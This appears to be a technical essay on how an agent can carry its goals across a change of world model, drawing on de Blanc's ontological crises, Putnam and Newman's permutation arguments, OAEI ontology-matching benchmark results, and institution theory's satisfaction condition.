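De Blanc's first two requirements conflict when the models have symmetries. Suppose the old and new models are the same coin model. The second requirement means that φ must match heads with one face and tails with the other, but the first rules out favouring either way of doing this. No rule that returns a single map can satisfy both. An agent could average over all the tied maps, but every state would then have a utility of 0.5, so the agent would no longer prefer any state to another.

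### New sensors and new bodies

Shared actions and observations rule out many symmetries. A corridor looks the same in a mirror, for example, but its mirror image exchanges "move left" with "move right". De Blanc assumes that these symbols keep their meaning, so the mirror image doesn't count as a symmetry and the agent can't confuse the two ends. If someone replaced the agent's wheels and cameras, and it had to match the new ones to the old by structure as well, every map that sends it to the right end would have an equally good counterpart that sends it to the left end.

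A similar ambiguity has appeared in experiments with simulated robots. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, trained one robot to imitate another with a different body, without telling it which states or movements corresponded. Their method compares distances within each robot's own space of states and actions. It looks for a matching u that minimises

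Σ |d(x, x′) − d(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where x and x′ are state-action pairs of the first robot and y and y′ are those of the second. It then rewards the imitator for making this minimum small.

The method worked in a mirrored maze and when a pole on a cart imitated a swinging pendulum, although the cart's space has five dimensions and the pendulum's has three. But when a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah, it learned to move forward with some random seeds and backward with others. Fickinger and colleagues had proved that, under suitable conditions, the method recovers the best behaviour only up to an isometry, a transformation that preserves all distances. They note that trying several seeds can find the right behaviour, but someone still has to recognise that forward is right. Many earlier methods used *proxy tasks*, which are tasks that had expert demonstrations in both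 bodies. Such demonstrations are inconvenient to obtain, but they provide the kind of information that is missing from the structure.

### Putnam's permutations and Newman's objection

Hilary Putnam raised the same problem for language, arguing that even the truth of all our sentences would not determine what our words refer to. We can permute the objects we talk about in any way and reinterpret every name and predicate to follow the permutation. Every sentence then keeps its truth value, although its words refer to different things. For example, if Ann is taller than Bob, and the permutation replaces Ann with a teapot and Bob with a spoon, then "taller than" stands for a relation that holds between the teapot and the spoon.

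The mathematician Max Newman had used a similar construction in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who thought that science describes only the structure of the external world. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes Newman's observation that for any collection of things, there are relations with "any assigned structure compatible with the cardinal number" of the collection. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* proves this by matching the objects of the desired structure one-to-one with things in the collection, and counting things as related whenever their counterparts are. So if we say only that the world has a certain structure, we say little more than that it contains enough things.

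This objection does not defeat de Blanc's method, because the transition and output matrices are given and he cannot redefine the relations as freely as Putnam and Newman do. Only a permutation that moves some states yet leaves both matrices unchanged causes trouble, and the corridor without a coin has none. Even with the unseen coin, the tie between heads and tails would be broken if the coin sometimes turned from tails to heads by itself but never back, since the two faces would then have different transition probabilities.

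In another version of Newman's objection, which is closer to de Blanc's set-up, the observational terms keep their meaning. Frank Ramsey proposed replacing a theory's theoretical terms with "there are some properties and relations such that...". William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued that the resulting sentence is true whenever the theory's observable consequences are, as long as there are enough objects. Ketland proved a slightly corrected version of their claim.

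Two of the replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggest ways to choose between maps. One is to admit only relations that are natural or causally significant. De Blanc's transition matrices already do something like this, since they record which state leads to which, but they still leave the coin's two faces tied. Demopoulos objects that theories can also make significant claims about non-natural relations. The same is surely true of goals, since people care about things like national borders.

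The other reply is to keep the meaning of predicates that apply to both observed and unobserved things, such as "extended". This looks more promising for the coin, because an agent that has seen other coins can recognise heads on them and apply the same predicate to the hidden one. But states in de Blanc's models have no parts or properties, so no predicate can apply to both a visible coin and a hidden one. He mentions larger, structured ontologies only as a subject for further work.

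Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that, because structural correspondences are so common, one counts as representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. Rats, for example, may plan routes using the connections between place cells, brain cells that are each active in a particular location, because these connections mirror the distances between places. Williams's restriction would settle the walker's case if someone had already decided that running forward counts as success, but an agent translating its goal still has to work out what counts as success.

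### Goals defined by observable consequences

The main later responses have changed the problem instead of improving de Blanc's criterion. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* starts from an example much like the coin. Two states have different rewards, but no experiment can distinguish them, and the agent can't learn which of two opposite policies is best. The paper contrasts this example with a donor in Dominica who pays to save someone in Africa from malaria. The donor may never see the result, but other people could measure it.

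The proposed solution is to attach rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every future observation, for every way the agent might act. If two states of a model agree on all these probabilities, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. A state that is indistinguishable from a lottery over other states must have the lottery's expected reward. Any model with the same actions and observations determines which instrumental state each of its own states corresponds to, so the reward applies to all such models without translation. The essay also proves that for every such reward that varies continuously, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

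This rules out the coin goal and some goals that seem reasonable. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by blocking a bullet with its own body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, all the outcomes in which it is destroyed are a single instrumental state, and it can't prefer those in which the person survives. The essay discusses several ways around this, such as letting the agent go on observing the world as a "ghost", but expresses doubt that the ghost would guarantee reasonable behaviour.

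Designers may still want to write a goal for one familiar model and extend it to all the others. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect de Blanc's map to produce a valid reward of the new kind. The essay suggests choosing the simplest valid extension instead, but leaves the details to future research. Training an AI system to report on the hidden variable wouldn't guarantee a solution either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct during training.

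Armstrong's framework for model splintering allows more general maps. It uses a relation, rather than a matrix φ, to specify which possible worlds of one model are compatible with which worlds of the other. In the simplest case, a set of worlds in one model can't be more probable than the set of all worlds compatible with it in the other. If both models give the coin equal probabilities of heads and tails, the relation passes this test whether it pairs heads with heads or heads with tails.

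*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a review by a category theorist, finds a yes-or-no relation too rigid for models whose features are connected only by probabilities. It suggests using a joint probability distribution over the worlds of both models instead. The reviewer expects that some sensible class of maps will cover the model changes that matter for splintering, but is certain that nobody had identified it yet.

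## How well matching systems find equal, broader and narrower terms

De Blanc's method ignores names, so it can't choose between heads and tails when they have the same place in the structure. Ontology matching systems mostly start from names, then use structure to add candidates or remove errors. OAEI has tested such systems for two decades, so there is good evidence about how well they work. They are good at finding equal terms with English labels, but much less good at finding broader and narrower terms.

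### How a matching system works

A system first pairs terms whose labels are identical, ignoring differences such as capital letters. For the other terms, it can measure how similar the spellings are or how many words the labels share. One such measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two labels together. "Conference paper" and "accepted conference paper" share two of three words, so they score about 0.67. The score is fairly high even though the second term is narrower than the first.

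Matcha, a system from a group of Portuguese researchers, has separate components for identical names, similar spellings and shared words. In *Matcha results in OAEI 2025*, Silva, Faria and colleagues describe a further component that uses a language model to turn each label into an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers. Labels with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Matcha measures this with the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

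cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Some labels mean the same thing but look different, such as "auditory tube" and "Eustachian tube". In the second step, the system therefore consults a background vocabulary. If a third ontology lists both names for one body part, the system can pair the two terms. Matcha and LogMap-Bio both have a component for this. LogMap-Bio is a biomedical version of LogMap, which has taken part in the campaigns since 2011.

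Third, the system can compare the terms' neighbours, such as their parents, children, properties and instances. Two classes called Chair are more likely to be the same if both are kinds of person than if one is a kind of person and the other a kind of furniture. The system usually needs some matches to start from, because it has to know whether the neighbours correspond.

These comparisons produce many more candidates than there are correct pairs, so the last step is to select among them. Systems typically keep pairs above a confidence threshold, and many allow each term only one partner. LogMap also checks candidates against the axioms. Suppose it had paired both Author and Paper with Submission. Every author would then be a paper, which contradicts the axiom that no person is a paper, so LogMap would have to drop at least one of the pairs.

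Agent-OM follows a similar sequence but uses large language models throughout. According to Qiang, Wang and Taylor's *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, it collects three kinds of information about each term: its name, any written description, and its place in the hierarchy and axioms. It ranks the candidates separately on each, then combines the ranks instead of averaging the scores. Averaging would give a term without a written description a low score just because one of its three scores was missing. Finally, a language model checks the best candidates in both directions.

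### Equal terms with English labels

In the Anatomy track, systems match 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy. The table gives some of the 2025 results from Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues, including a baseline that pairs only identical labels. The fifth column gives recall on the correct pairs whose labels still differ after normalisation.

| System | Pairs returned | Precision | Recall | Recall, different labels | F-measure |
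|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical labels only | 946 | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0 | 0.766 |
| LogMap | 1,402 | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.602 | 0.881 |
| LogMap-Bio | 1,561 | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.766 | 0.898 |
| LogMapLLM | 1,324 | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.588 | 0.899 |
| Agent-OM | 1,396 | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.698 | 0.920 |
| Matcha | 1,485 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.820 | 0.941 |

Matcha's precision implies that about 1,412 of its 1,485 pairs were correct and about 73 were wrong. It missed about 105 of the 1,516 pairs in the reference alignment. In about 103 of those, the two terms had different labels, since Matcha's recall was 0.82 on the roughly 570 such pairs in the reference.

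The baseline's F-measure of 0.766 shows that much of the task requires only string comparison. OAEI's *Anatomy* explains that people had manually harmonised the two ontologies, which produced many trivial matches. Recall on matching pairs with different labels is therefore a better guide to how systems would do on unharmonised ontologies, and it varies much more than the F-measure does. The system LSMatch had an F-measure of 0.761 but found only 3.7% of these pairs.

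Comparing LogMap with LogMap-Bio gives a rough idea of what background vocabularies add. LogMap-Bio found about 96 more correct pairs than LogMap, but also about 63 more wrong ones, and took 1,750 seconds instead of 8.

Scores are lower on most of the five tasks in the Bio-ML track, which uses larger medical ontologies. Without training examples, the best F-measure was 0.908 for matching the diseases in the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCIT) with those in the Disease Ontology (DOID). On the other four tasks it was between 0.715 and 0.790. Three different systems had the best score on at least one task. Training can help a lot. BioGITOM, a system based on neural networks, went from 0.640 to 0.787 on a task about rare and genetic diseases when it could learn from 30% of the correct pairs. (The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because, as OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* explains, the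 test for trained systems uses only the remaining 70%.)

Bio-ML also has an easier test, in which a system ranks a short list of candidates for each term. When matching body parts in SNOMED, a clinical terminology, with those in FMA, an anatomy ontology, Matcha ranked the correct candidate first for 93.5% of terms. When it had to search the whole ontology for matches, its recall was only 0.502. An agent translating its goal would face the harder task, unless someone gave it a short list of possible translations.

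### Other languages

The MultiFarm track tests how well systems match ontologies when the labels change but the structure doesn't. Its organisers translated seven conference ontologies into 12 languages, and systems have to match, for example, one ontology in German with a different one in Portuguese. LSMatch-Multilingual had the best F-measure in 2025, 0.44, with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.30. Matcha's F-measure was 0.26.

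LogMap's results are the most informative. Its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.58 on the English originals, compared with 0.87 and only 0.10 on MultiFarm. The two evaluations cover somewhat different pairs of ontologies and average the results differently, but the reference pairs have the same origin, and translation doesn't change the class hierarchy or axioms. The structure alone was evidently not enough for LogMap to find most of the pairs, though it made few false matches. Matcha returned many more pairs, but about three quarters of them were wrong.

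Non-English labels can be a problem even when both vocabularies use the same language. The multilingual archaeology track takes two vocabularies with terms in English, French, German and Italian, and keeps only one language in each. Averaged over the systems, the F-measure was 0.47 for German with German and 0.44 for English with English, but only 0.22 for Italian with Italian and 0.17 for French with French. For French with Italian it was 0.04, and only Agent-OM found any correct pairs. These tests are tiny, though. A closely related test with the same two vocabularies has only 18 correct pairs, so a single pair can change a score considerably.

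### Confident errors

The Circular Economy track, which is about reusing and recycling materials, has 45 correct pairs. Matcha found 39 of them but also returned 222 wrong pairs. Its confidence values ranged from 0.6 to 1, and every pair with a value of 1 was wrong.

Silva and colleagues report that most of Matcha's false matches on this track were between terms with the same name. As with the two Chairs in the toy example, an identical label gives a system its strongest evidence for a match, even though the label can have different meanings in the two ontologies. LogMap had the best F-measure on the track, 0.646, but half of the pairs it returned were wrong. According to Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues, when a false match came from identical names, all or most of the systems made it, so checking whether the systems agreed would not have exposed the error.

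Discarding every pair to which Matcha gave a confidence below 0.9 would have removed 176 of its 222 wrong pairs and none of the correct ones. However, the organisers found that threshold by using the correct answers, which an agent translating its own goal would not have. If the agent had kept only the most confident matches here, all of them would have been wrong.

### Broader, narrower and overlapping terms

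A new model may have no exact equivalent of an old term but still have a broader or narrower one. The difference matters because an agent that translated the goal of making diamonds into the broader goal of making crystals could satisfy the new goal by making table salt.

In 2025, OAEI introduced a track for these relations called Beyond Equivalence. Half of its ten data sets pair large industrial product classifications, which companies use to catalogue what they buy and sell. For two of these classifications, eClass and UNSPSC, the reference alignment has 57,786 correspondences, of which only 329 link equal terms and 55,573 link terms that overlap. A system that returned every equal pair and nothing else would have perfect precision but a recall of about 0.6%.

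Ordinary scoring gives no credit for a correspondence with the wrong relation, so OAEI also uses a measure called *isAmong*, which gives partial credit. It replaces each correspondence, in both the system's answer and the reference, with the set of classes in the other ontology that the term could fall under if the correspondence is correct. It then computes precision and recall from the overlap between the two sets.

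Suppose, in a simplified case, that the reference makes "espresso machine" narrower than "kitchen appliance", which covers four classes: coffee makers, kettles, toasters and blenders. A system instead returns that "espresso machine" equals "coffee maker". The system's set has one class, which is among the four in the reference set. Its precision for this term is therefore 1 and its recall is 1/4, so its F-measure is

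2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

Under ordinary scoring, it would get nothing for this answer.

Even with partial credit, the highest average score on the industrial classifications was MDMapper's 12.7%. Much of that came from one data set, ETIM and eClass, where MDMapper scored 39.5% and almost two thirds of the correct pairs are equal terms. It averaged about 6% on the other four. The remaining five data sets, which are smaller and come from research on matching, were easier. LogMap had the best average on these, 30.6%, and did best on the two sets in which most correct pairs are equal terms.

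These scores partly reflect what the systems try to do. OAEI notes that most of the five participants have limited support for relations other than equality, with MDMapper as the exception. The usual methods also don't extend easily to these relations, because they rely on similarity, which is symmetric. "Conference paper" is exactly as similar to "accepted conference paper" as the other way round, so a similarity score can't determine which term is broader. Qiang and colleagues report that when two terms are very similar, Agent-OM can't determine whether they are equal or, if not, which is narrower. They therefore entered it only for one-to-one matches between equal terms.

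In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to find both equal and broader terms with one system. For each old term, AgentMap retrieves the five new terms with the most similar embeddings and uses a language model to check whether any of them is equal to it. If one is, a second prompt has the model compare that candidate with its most similar parent and child, in case either has a more suitable level of detail. If none is equal, a third prompt has the model pick the closest broader term. When none of the candidates is broader, AgentMap replaces them with their parents and repeats the third prompt, going up at most two levels of the hierarchy. It also searches the 20 nearest terms for an identical label or synonym. If it finds one, it reports the terms as equal, even when the language model picked a broader term.

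The test resembles an ontological crisis in that some old terms have no equal in the new ontology. Song and colleagues deleted the equal term for between 37% and 76% of the old terms, depending on the task, which made the deleted term's parent the correct answer. They did not identify these old terms to AgentMap. The table gives the share of old terms for which AgentMap returned both the right new term and the right relation.

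| Ontologies | Equal term present | Equal term deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED and FMA (body parts) | 0.957 | 0.354 |
| SNOMED and NCIT (drugs) | 0.981 | 0.378 |
| NCIT and DOID (diseases) | 0.944 | 0.513 |
| HeLiS and FoodOn (food) | 0.753 | 0.174 |

Confusing the two relations did not cause most of the failures. When Song and colleagues told AgentMap in advance to look for a broader term, its accuracy was still only about 0.40 on the two SNOMED tasks, 0.56 on diseases and 0.28 on food. When it did not search up the hierarchy, its accuracy on deleted body-part terms fell from 0.354 to 0.148. Older methods that only rank terms by their embeddings were almost always wrong on the SNOMED tasks.

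The scoring is strict because it counts a grandparent as an error, even though a grandparent is also a broader term. The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, was small, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. But replacing it with any of three larger open models made little difference, and Song and colleagues attribute AgentMap's advantage mainly to its sequence of steps.

A more serious limitation for goal translation is that every old term in the test has a correct answer. If AgentMap finds no broader term after two levels, it has to choose one from the terms it has already seen. The test therefore doesn't measure whether AgentMap can recognise that a term has no suitable counterpart, which an agent would need to know before acting on a translated goal.

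### A plateau, and what language models add

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that the top systems have made little substantial progress in tracks that match classes and properties, and describe "a performance plateau being reached by existing strategies". On the Anatomy track, Matcha's F-measure was the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the best systems of 2007 to 2010 had already reached about 0.88. The organisers note that developers of established systems tend to work on new tracks instead of improving their results on old ones.

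One exception is ALIN, which has competed since 2016 and improved from 0.851 to 0.912 on Anatomy in one year. Two new systems also set records in a track on matching encyclopedia-like databases. Some of the remaining errors may be in the reference alignments. Qiang and colleagues say that some of these lack correct pairs, so a system that finds those pairs loses precision. The OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) scheduled the next results for 30 September. The campaign repeats Anatomy, Bio-ML and Beyond Equivalence, which will make the two years easy to compare.

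In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) add a language model to LogMap, an established matching system, to check only the doubtful cases. The combined system, LogMapLLM, had an F-measure 0.015 to 0.046 higher than ordinary LogMap's on all five Bio-ML tasks without training examples. On Anatomy, it returned about 69 fewer wrong pairs, but also about nine fewer correct ones. It found no more of the pairs with different labels, which makes sense because a model that only checks LogMap's candidates can't add new pairs.

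Results in *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) suggest that selecting pairs well can matter as much as comparing them well. The system combines six measures of similarity, then keeps a pair only if each term is the other's best available partner, which Rovai calls stable matching. On Anatomy, this step raised the F-measure from 0.728 to 0.832. Precision rose from 0.711 to 0.963, and recall fell only slightly. Changing the weights of the six measures made almost no difference, because most of the classes have no properties or instances to compare, so the system relied on labels whatever the weights were. On the conference ontologies, where labels overlap less, the same method scored only 0.438.

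Stable matching works on Anatomy because most terms there have at most one correct partner. That often doesn't hold when a world model changes. For instance, when the diamond maximizer discovers isotopes, its old term "carbon" covers both carbon-12 and carbon-14. A rule that allows each term only one partner would make it match "carbon" to only one of them, perhaps without recognizing that there was a choice.

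*OntoAligner-Ensemble* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues, 2026) combines five systems by voting: a spelling comparison, a neural network that learns from the ontology's links, and three language models from different developers. One version accepts a pair if at least three of the five vote for it, and another accepts a pair if at least two of the language models do. On five of eight tasks, one of these versions had the best F-measure or tied for it. The largest improvement was in matching fish with zooplankton, where the language models together scored 96.5%, compared with 64% for an established system, although this task has only 15 correct pairs. On Anatomy, the language models together scored 91.6%, below Matcha's 94.1%.

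Voting did little to help find broader and narrower terms. The ensemble only identifies whether two terms match, not whether one is equal to, broader than or narrower than the other. On one Beyond Equivalence data set, where about nine tenths of the correct pairs are broader or narrower terms, every method found less than 10% of them. Part of the reason is again a limit on matches per term. The ensemble keeps only one match for each of the 334 terms in the first ontology, so it could have found at most 44% of the 762 correct pairs.

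Language models may also do well on a public benchmark because its answers were in their training data. Macilenti, Stellato and Fiorelli (2024), in *Prompting is not all you need*, repeated earlier GPT-4 matching experiments, then applied the same methods to a reference alignment that had not been published online. The methods did significantly worse than on the public conference ontologies. GPT-4 may have memorised the public answers, but the unpublished task was also larger and included more complicated relations, and any of these three differences could explain the drop. The 2026 experiments don't settle the question, because Rovai and Babaei Giglou and colleagues scored their systems against published reference alignments, and Song and colleagues built their test from published ones.

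### When the labels are missing

The Pharmacogenomics track comes closest in the campaign to matching without names. Its data are statements about how genes affect the response to drugs, for example that patients with a certain version of the gene CYP2D6 will not experience the expected effect of codeine. The data format can link only two things at a time, so each statement becomes an unnamed object linked to a drug, a genetic factor and an effect. Two objects represent the same statement if they link to the same things.

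De Blanc's states have no usable names either, and only their relations to the shared actions and observations can identify them. In Pharmacogenomics, the drugs, genes and effects play the role of those actions and observations.

No team registered for the track in 2025, so the organisers ran some of the systems from other tracks. None of them matched any statements in the full tasks. LogMap matched drugs and genes but not the unnamed objects. When the organisers gave these objects labels, LogMap matched them. When they kept the labels but changed what the objects were linked to, its answers stayed the same. They concluded that LogMap appears to use only labels here and not the neighbours, which determine whether two statements are the same.

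Matcha did a little better. It ran out of memory on all three tasks, the smallest of which has about 5,000 statements, but it could match two unnamed objects when the organisers gave it only those two. Its results were erratic, though. Each object has links to its parts in both directions. Removing the links in one direction made the match disappear, but removing the links in both directions from one of the objects sometimes did not, even though that leaves less evidence that the objects are the same.

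Existing systems fail here, but that does not prove that structure is insufficient. A short program that compared the sets of linked drugs, genes and effects would find the identical statements, at least when no information is missing. Developers have had little reason to build such methods into general systems, because nearly every other track provides labels. Anatomy is one of those tracks, so Matcha's score of 0.941 on it is weak evidence of how well Matcha would match two models whose states are unlabelled.

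Matching systems that use language models still depend on words. Qiang and colleagues warn that names consisting only of codes may confuse these models, because the codes have no meaning in ordinary language. The internal states of a learned world model are more like those codes than like "auditory tube". High scores on labelled ontologies are more relevant to an agent that can describe its new model in words, since a matching system could work from the descriptions. But someone would still have to check that the descriptions were accurate, and the false matches in Circular Economy show that a familiar word is weak evidence that the term has its usual meaning.

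Instances may be a better starting point for an agent without labels. One component of Matcha pairs two classes if they share many instances. The heating agent could do something similar without using names, by applying both of its models to the same thermometer readings and checking which new states tend to occur when the old model's state is "mild". This would reveal little about warm air between cold walls if the room had never been in that state, and it would not show which side of the unseen coin is heads.

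## Translation between logics that preserves truth

A matching system returns pairs of terms, but an agent's goal is usually a longer statement, such as "every diamond is in the vault". After the agent replaces its old terms with new ones, it needs to know that the translated statement is true in the same circumstances as the original. Institution theory, a general theory of logics, defines when this holds, for changes of logic as well as changes of vocabulary. However, a translation can meet this definition and still give the agent a different goal.

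### The parts of a logic

Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed institution theory in the late 1970s for formal specification, in which engineers use logic to describe what a program should do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, specifiers were using many different logics, but much of the theory of specification, such as how to divide a large specification into modules, did not depend on which logic they used. Goguen and Burstall wanted to prove such results once for all these logics, so they needed a general definition of a logic. They called it an *institution*, half as a joke, because the communities around particular formalisms had become institutions with their own conferences and user groups.

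An institution has signatures, sentences, models and a truth relation. Propositional logic is a simple example. Suppose the heating agent's old vocabulary has two symbols, *warm* and *lit*, which form its *signature*. Words like "and" and "not" belong to the logic, not the signature. The *sentences* are everything that can be built from the symbols and these words, such as "warm and not lit". A *model* makes each symbol true or false, so this signature has four models. The truth relation, written M ⊨ ρ, holds when sentence ρ is true in model M, which one can check with a truth table.

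(A logician's model is one complete way things could be. It is therefore closer to a single state of an agent's world model than to the whole world model.)

Suppose the agent's new signature has three symbols: *airWarm*, *wallsWarm* and *lampOn*. A *signature morphism* σ sends each old symbol to a new one. Here σ sends *warm* to *airWarm* and *lit* to *lampOn*, and no old symbol goes to *wallsWarm*. A morphism can also send two old symbols to the same new one, which can turn a consistent sentence into a contradiction. If *p* and *q* both become *r*, then "*p* and not *q*" becomes "*r* and not *r*".

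A signature morphism σ translates sentences from the old vocabulary to the new one by replacing the symbols. It translates models in the opposite direction. To translate a new model M′, one gives each old symbol the truth value that M′ gives to its translation. The result, called the *reduct* of M′ and written M′|σ, is a model in the old vocabulary that leaves out the walls.

### The satisfaction condition

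Goguen and Burstall required that a translated sentence be true in a new model exactly when the original sentence is true in that model's reduct:

M′ ⊨ σ(ρ) if and only if M′|σ ⊨ ρ.

This is the *satisfaction condition*, which Goguen describes on UCSD's *Institutions* page as the invariance of truth under change of notation. The table shows the check for "warm and not lit" in three of the eight new models.

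| New model | "airWarm and not lampOn" | Reduct | "warm and not lit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm air, cold walls, lamp off | true | warm, not lit | true |
| Warm air, cold walls, lamp on | false | warm, lit | false |
| Cold air, warm walls, lamp off | false | not warm, not lit | false |

The condition is easy to prove for every propositional sentence. For a single symbol, both sides have the same truth value, the one M′ assigns. "And" and "not" combine these values in the same way on both sides, so the two sides also match for longer sentences. Logics with quantifiers ("every", "some") need a more careful proof, but the condition holds for first-order logic, higher-order logic and many others. *Proof Scores* (2025), a survey of a method for verifying programs, states the condition for a logic of data types and describes it as central to work on modularity.

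Some computer scientists thought half of the condition would be enough, so that the original sentence is true in the reduct whenever its translation is true. An agent that achieved its translated goal would then also have achieved the original one. But the translated goal might exclude other states that satisfied the original, so a utility function, which has to score every state, needs both halves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two arguments for the full condition. Almost none of the theory's general results hold without it, and Goguen argued that the logics that violate it have badly chosen signature morphisms.

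### Changing the logic as well

A new world model might be written in a different logic from the old one. A *comorphism* translates one logic into another with three maps: Φ sends old signatures to new ones, α sends old sentences to new ones, and β sends new models back to old ones. The maps have to fit together when the signature changes, and they must satisfy

M′ ⊨ α(ρ) if and only if β(M′) ⊨ ρ.

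The translation from OWL into first-order logic is a good example. Consider the axiom that every author writes some paper. In the notation of description logic, on which OWL is based, this is

Author ⊑ ∃writes.Paper.

The signature map Φ turns each class into a predicate with one argument and each property into a predicate with two, which gives Author(x), Paper(x) and writes(x, y). The expression ∃writes.Paper stands for the class of things that write at least one paper, so α translates it as ∃y (writes(x, y) ∧ Paper(y)). The symbol ⊑ means that everything in the first class is in the second. The whole axiom therefore becomes

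∀x (Author(x) → ∃y (writes(x, y) ∧ Paper(y))).

The model map β leaves models almost unchanged, because models in both logics consist of a set of things, with a subset for each class and a set of pairs for each property. The axiom is true in both logics if Ann is the only author and has written a paper, but false in both if Bob is also an author and has written nothing.

Comorphisms also preserve logical consequence: if a conclusion follows from some old axioms, its translation follows from the translated axioms. This is because β sends any new model of the translated axioms to an old model in which, by the condition, the original axioms are true. The conclusion is true there too, so its translation is true in the new model. The reverse holds if every old model is the image under β of some new model. A program that proves theorems in first-order logic can then answer questions about an OWL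 ontology.

### Which translations exist and what they lose

Mossakowski and Kutz, in *The Onto-Logical Translation Graph*, describe the translations between common ontology languages. The table gives a selection.

| From | To | What the translation does |
|---|---|---|
| OWL | First-order logic | Represents models exactly |
| Relational database schemes | First-order logic with types | Turns tables into predicates |
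| RDF, a format for subject–predicate–object statements | OWL | Turns each statement into an object with three links |
| Propositional logic | First-order logic | Preserves truth, but reading models back discards the set of objects |
| OBO 1.4, a biomedical ontology language | OWL | Covers only part of OBO |
| OBO 1.4 | First-order logic | Covers all of OBO by encoding the remaining features |

Most of these translations go from a less expressive language to a more expressive one. Translating in the other direction usually loses something. For example, OBO allows an ontology to limit how many parts a thing has even if "part of" is transitive (parts of parts are also parts). OWL forbids such limits because a program could not always decide what follows from axioms that include them.

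*Semantics of the Distributed Ontology Language* (Mossakowski, Kutz and Lange) gives a similar example about proper parts (parts that are not the whole). OWL can state that proper parthood is transitive or that nothing is a proper part of its own proper part, but not both. An agent that moved from first-order logic to OWL would have to drop one of these axioms, and its new ontology would then allow states that the old one excluded.

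The Distributed Ontology Language (DOL) lets people combine ontologies written in different logics. In an example by Mossakowski and colleagues, a propositional ontology lists basic categories, such as regions of space and intervals of time. An OWL ontology declares the same categories under longer names and adds simple facts about parts. Mossakowski and colleagues then state in DOL that the first ontology can be interpreted in the second, specifying the translation between the logics and the renamings, such as S to SpaceRegion. They build a third ontology by translating the OWL one into Common Logic, a more expressive language, and adding the axioms about parts that OWL couldn't express.

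The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium, published version 1.0 of the standard as *Distributed Ontology, Model, and Specification Language* (2018), which also covers software models and specifications. OMG's overview page, *Distributed Ontology, Model, and Specification Language (DOL)*, lists the checks that DOL makes possible, such as whether a combination is consistent and whether it has the intended consequences. The Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets) does similar work for a closely related language. It displays the ontologies and translations as a graph and lets people prove claims about them.

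Mossakowski and colleagues met strong reservations on the standards committee about category theory, the abstract mathematics Goguen and Burstall had used in their definition. They therefore based much of DOL on a simpler version of the definition, in which symbols can be added to a signature but never removed or renamed. This works for an agent that only adds terms to its ontology, but an agent whose old terms disappear needs the original version.

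### Carrying a utility function across

Let U be a utility function that gives a number to each old model. One can value a new model by reading it back in the old vocabulary and applying U:

U′(M′) = U(M′|σ).

This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, except that the reduct is a single old model rather than a probability distribution over old states, so no averaging is needed. For a goal sentence ρ, let U be 1 where ρ is true and 0 elsewhere. By the satisfaction condition, U′(M′) is 1 exactly when M′ ⊨ σ(ρ). The agent therefore assigns each new model the same utility whether it translates the sentence or the utility function.

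The translation also stays exact over many changes of ontology. Reading a model back from a third vocabulary to the second, and then to the first, gives the same result as reading it back in one step with the combined morphism. By contrast, if an agent used a matching method that translated a term correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, the probability that the term would survive ten changes would be only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Exact composition doesn't correct mistakes, though, so if the first morphism is wrong, the later ones will preserve the wrong goal.

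So far, each old symbol has mapped to a single new symbol, but the diamond maximizer needs to replace "carbon" with a longer expression. *Institutionalising ontology-based semantic integration* (Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou, 2008) describes the standard way to do this in first-order logic. Each old predicate maps to a formula in the new vocabulary, and another formula specifies which objects in the new model count as objects in the old one.

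Suppose the old ontology contains only atoms, and the new one contains nuclei and electrons. Carbon(x) could become "x is a nucleus with six protons", and the further formula could be "x is a nucleus". The old sentence "everything is carbon" then becomes "every nucleus has six protons". Without the restriction to nuclei, a single electron would make the translated sentence false. To compute the reduct, one discards everything except the nuclei and counts those with six protons as carbon.

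This is a precise version of the step that Arbital calls utility rebinding. It gives the right result once someone has supplied the formulas, but does not find them itself. "Six protons and six neutrons" would satisfy the condition just as well, even though it excludes carbon-14.

### An exact translation of the wrong goal

Suppose the old and new ontologies both have the terms "diamond" and "graphite", and a signature morphism sends "diamond" to "graphite". The satisfaction condition still holds, because its proof does not depend on what the symbols mean. In the reduct, which describes a new state in the agent's old vocabulary, every piece of graphite appears as a diamond. An agent that valued diamonds would therefore make graphite, and the sentence "there are a million diamonds" would be true in the reduct once it had made a million pieces.

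The condition excludes some bad translations, such as translating every sentence as "true". Under that translation, a sentence and its negation would both be true in every new model, but they can't both be true in the reduct. In effect, the condition preserves the meaning of logical words such as "not" and "every" but allows the meaning of "diamond" to change.

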